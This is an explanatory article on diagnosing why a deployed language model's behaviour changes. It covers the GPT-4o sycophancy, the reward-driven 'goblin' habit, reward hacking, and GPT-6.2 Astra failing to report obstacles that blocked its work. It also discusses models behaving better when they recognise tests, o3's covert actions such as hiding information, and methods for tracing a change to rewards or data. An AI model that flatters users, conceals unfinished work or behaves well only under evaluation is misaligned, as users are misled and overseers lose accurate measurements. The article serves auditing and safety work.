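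By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before launch. It would also treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when they were hard to measure and the A/B results looked good.

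Replies became more balanced after the rollback, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The case fits the pattern of changed conduct and surviving skill, since the maths and coding tests revealed no problem, but OpenAI published no scores that would show how well skill survived.

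### The goblins

OpenAI's first explanation also promised users a choice of several default personalities. One that it later offered, "Nerdy", led to the second incident. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures as metaphors, and at the time this didn't seem especially alarming.

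The rise was larger with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI split the replies by personality setting and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of replies gives the ratio between the two rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}=\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78$$

Nerdy replies therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other replies. This was partly because the setting's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The difference alone doesn't show how much was due to the prompt, to training, or to the tastes of the people who chose the setting.

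OpenAI then audited the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning replies to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favour. If each of 21 datasets were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

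This result is correlational. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Researchers could test the word itself by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same reply and scoring it again. But the correlation may be enough to explain how the habit grew, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a highly rated reply more probable, whether or not the goblins raised its score.

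OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only in training with the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training, found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, and concluded that the style had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. That is plausible, but both increases could also have a common cause, such as another reward or a batch of new data. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished these explanations, but OpenAI didn't report one.

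OpenAI also describes a loop that could have carried the habit from one model to the next. Training rewards playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which strengthens the habit further. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples could have contributed to the habit, but the search can't establish by how much.

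What happened next was closer to an experiment. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. They would have dropped even if training had played no part, because moving the Nerdy users to the ordinary rate would by itself remove about two-thirds of all mentions. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence, because it never had the Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, so the prompt can't have been the whole cause.

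GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the source, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes, a later model that didn't mention goblins would support the general explanation but wouldn't show which change mattered more.

The investigation succeeded partly because the word "goblin" is easy to count. It did not explain the overfamiliarity that users had first complained about. Overfamiliarity has no single word to search for, and a model could stop mentioning goblins and still be too familiar with users.

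### GPT-6.2 Astra and tests that a model recognises

Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because it fell short of safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The company instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with a cheaper model called Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

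OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two alignment tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A user may then believe that a job is finished when it isn't. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions, so the models could report obstacles but often didn't. On most alignment tests the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, so the overall result, like the single misalignment rate in EMERGE, didn't show a change in one kind of honesty.

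Users noticed changes in manner too. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) mentions complaints that Astra communicated in a confusing way. In one, a reviewer had asked for a new video game level, and after two hours the model stopped to ask which of two obscure file names another part of its own process would use. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that most of the feedback was negative, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". People who post reviews aren't a random sample of users, but a test of finished work could easily miss the problems they describe.

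The steady alignment scores are hard to interpret for another reason. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, according to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of test prompts as tests. If it misbehaves at rate $b_{\text{aware}}$ on those and $b_{\text{unaware}}$ on the rest, the test measures

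$$b_{\text{measured}}=a\,b_{\text{aware}}+(1-a)\,b_{\text{unaware}} .$$

In a hypothetical case, an old model recognises 20% of the tests as tests, behaves perfectly on those, and misbehaves on 10% of the rest, so its measured misbehaviour rate is 8%. A new model recognises half of the tests, also behaves perfectly on those, and misbehaves on 16% of the rest, so its measured rate is also 8%. With real users, who mostly aren't testing it, the new model would behave considerably worse than the old one.

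There is evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card in which Anthropic suppressed an internal direction that tracked whether a Claude model seemed to be in a test or a conversation. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, while suppressing random directions had much smaller effects. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 against covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. The rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, and the researchers think that greater awareness of being tested was part of the reason. But the share of replies in which o3 voiced this awareness rose only from 2.3% to 4.5%. That 2.2-point rise can't directly account for most of the 12.6-point drop, so if awareness played a large part, o3 must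 have left most of it unspoken.

Mowshowitz argues that equal scores for GPT-6.2 mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The invented case shows how that could be true, but without an estimate of how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, we can't tell from the scores whether its behavior got worse, stayed the same or improved a little. The rise in unreported obstacles is easier to believe, because awareness of a test would normally make a model look more honest.

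### Causes other than training

When users report that a model has changed, the cause may be something other than its weights. An audit should rule out such causes first, because they are easier to check than training.

The system prompt is the easiest place to start. OpenAI's emergency fix to GPT-4o and its instruction about goblins both altered a model's behaviour without retraining it. A new personality setting or memory feature can do the same, because each adds text the model reads before it answers. To check for this, an auditor can send the same messages to the same dated version of the model through the API, with a fixed system prompt and no memory. If the new behaviour disappears, the added text is the likely cause.

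Another possible cause is a fault in serving, the process of running a finished model on a company's computers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping faults made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the first sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, that share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

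Users' reports contradicted one another. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others saw nothing unusual. With the third fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

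To check for a serving fault, engineers can run the same checkpoint on a server known to work and compare its next-token probabilities with those from the live system. The weights are identical, so any large difference must come from the serving. Outsiders can't do this, but they can compare platforms. For example, the second and third of Anthropic's faults did not affect Claude on other companies' cloud services.

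A long conversation can also change a model's manner. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some thousands of steps long. They copied the state of a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

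A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). Drift is the average score after filler minus the average after the real session. The team tried one session on 23 models, and 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. For example, after filler, one Claude model said it had no preferences, but after the coding session it chose Python. The drift often appeared by the earliest point measured, and it usually survived compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary.

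These figures come from five questions about coding. On the full set of 25 questions, 22 of the 23 models drifted less. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), although a count of features such as hedging phrases showed the same broad shift. Excerpts from unrelated sessions changed the models' manner by a similar amount, so the cause seems to be agentic work in general rather than anything a particular user said.

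The models' manner changed in this study even though their weights did not, and they made more accurate tool calls on continuations of the same task than they did without the session. Ding and colleagues attribute the improved accuracy to useful information about the task in the session. A change in a deployed model's manner while its skill survives therefore doesn't prove that it was fine-tuned. Starting a new session is a simple way to check whether the earlier session caused the change. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role also restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that the interruption may matter more than the reminder.

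### Comparing the old model with the new one

If the change persists in a new session with the same system prompt and the serving system working correctly, the next step is to run the old and new models on the same prompts with the same settings. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote which reply.

Real conversations make better prompts than invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes the openings of users' conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI reports that these realistic prompts seem to make models much less aware of being tested. The method works less well for very rare faults, which may not occur in the sample. The openings also contain the old model's replies, and the new model may copy their tone, so some prompts should consist only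 of a user's first message.

The number of replies matters as much as their source. Suppose the old model flatters users in 2% of replies ($p_1$) and the new one in 5% ($p_2$). The auditor wants a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). With $\bar p$ for the average of the two rates, the number of replies needed from each model is

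$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% significance (in a two-sided test) and 80% power. Putting in the rates gives

$$n=\frac{(0.509+0.218)^2}{0.03^2}\approx 590 .$$

In a typical test of this size, the old model would flatter the user about 12 times and the new one about 29 times. With only 100 replies from each model, the expected counts would be 2 and 5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

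The formula assumes that the replies are independent. Ten replies to each of 59 prompts make 590, but replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.3, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many replies, or about 2,200 per model. Using more prompts is usually better than collecting more replies to each one.

Grading errors also raise the number of replies needed. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the flattering replies and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The two models' measured rates would be about 4.5% and 6.9%, which shrinks the gap from 3 points to 2.3, and detecting it would take about 1,600 independent replies per model. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o may have been large enough, but nobody was measuring sycophancy, so a bigger sample wouldn't have helped.

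Once the comparison shows a difference, splitting the results by setting can narrow the search, as it did with the goblins. In live traffic, splitting also helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in how people use it. If the share of replies written in the Nerdy style had doubled from 2.5% to 5%, total mentions of goblins would have risen by about 66% with the same model. But an auditor who tests twenty settings at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the model hasn't changed, so a suspicious setting needs a second test on new replies.

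### Tracing the change to its source

Outsiders can get this far, at least while the old model is still available. The remaining steps need the developer's records. For each reward, engineers can take replies to the same task and compare the scores of those that show the behaviour with the scores of those that don't. For a stronger test, they can edit one reply so that only the behaviour differs, then score both versions. If the warmer of two equally accurate replies always scores higher, for example, the reward favours warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth study gives reason to worry about that.

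The engineers can then search the fine-tuning data for examples of the behaviour and look up which model wrote them. A search can miss the source when the behaviour is hard to describe. Removing the examples it finds may also fail to stop the behaviour, as happened with Gemini's confusion about the year. The data may therefore still be the cause even if the fault persists after filtering.

The decisive step is to retrain from the same checkpoint without the suspected reward or data, as in the attribution experiments. OpenAI's published account of the goblin investigation does not include this step. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a cheaper run on a small one may not reproduce the fault.

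Finding the cause takes more training runs when an update combines several changes. The flattery that followed the GPT-4o update had at least three possible causes: thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users, memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, so adding them one at a time to the old recipe might have shown nothing. Removing them one at a time from the full update would reveal any change the flattery depended on. For example, if it needed both the user feedback and the memory change, removing either would stop it. Testing all eight combinations would also show whether two of the changes were enough to cause it.
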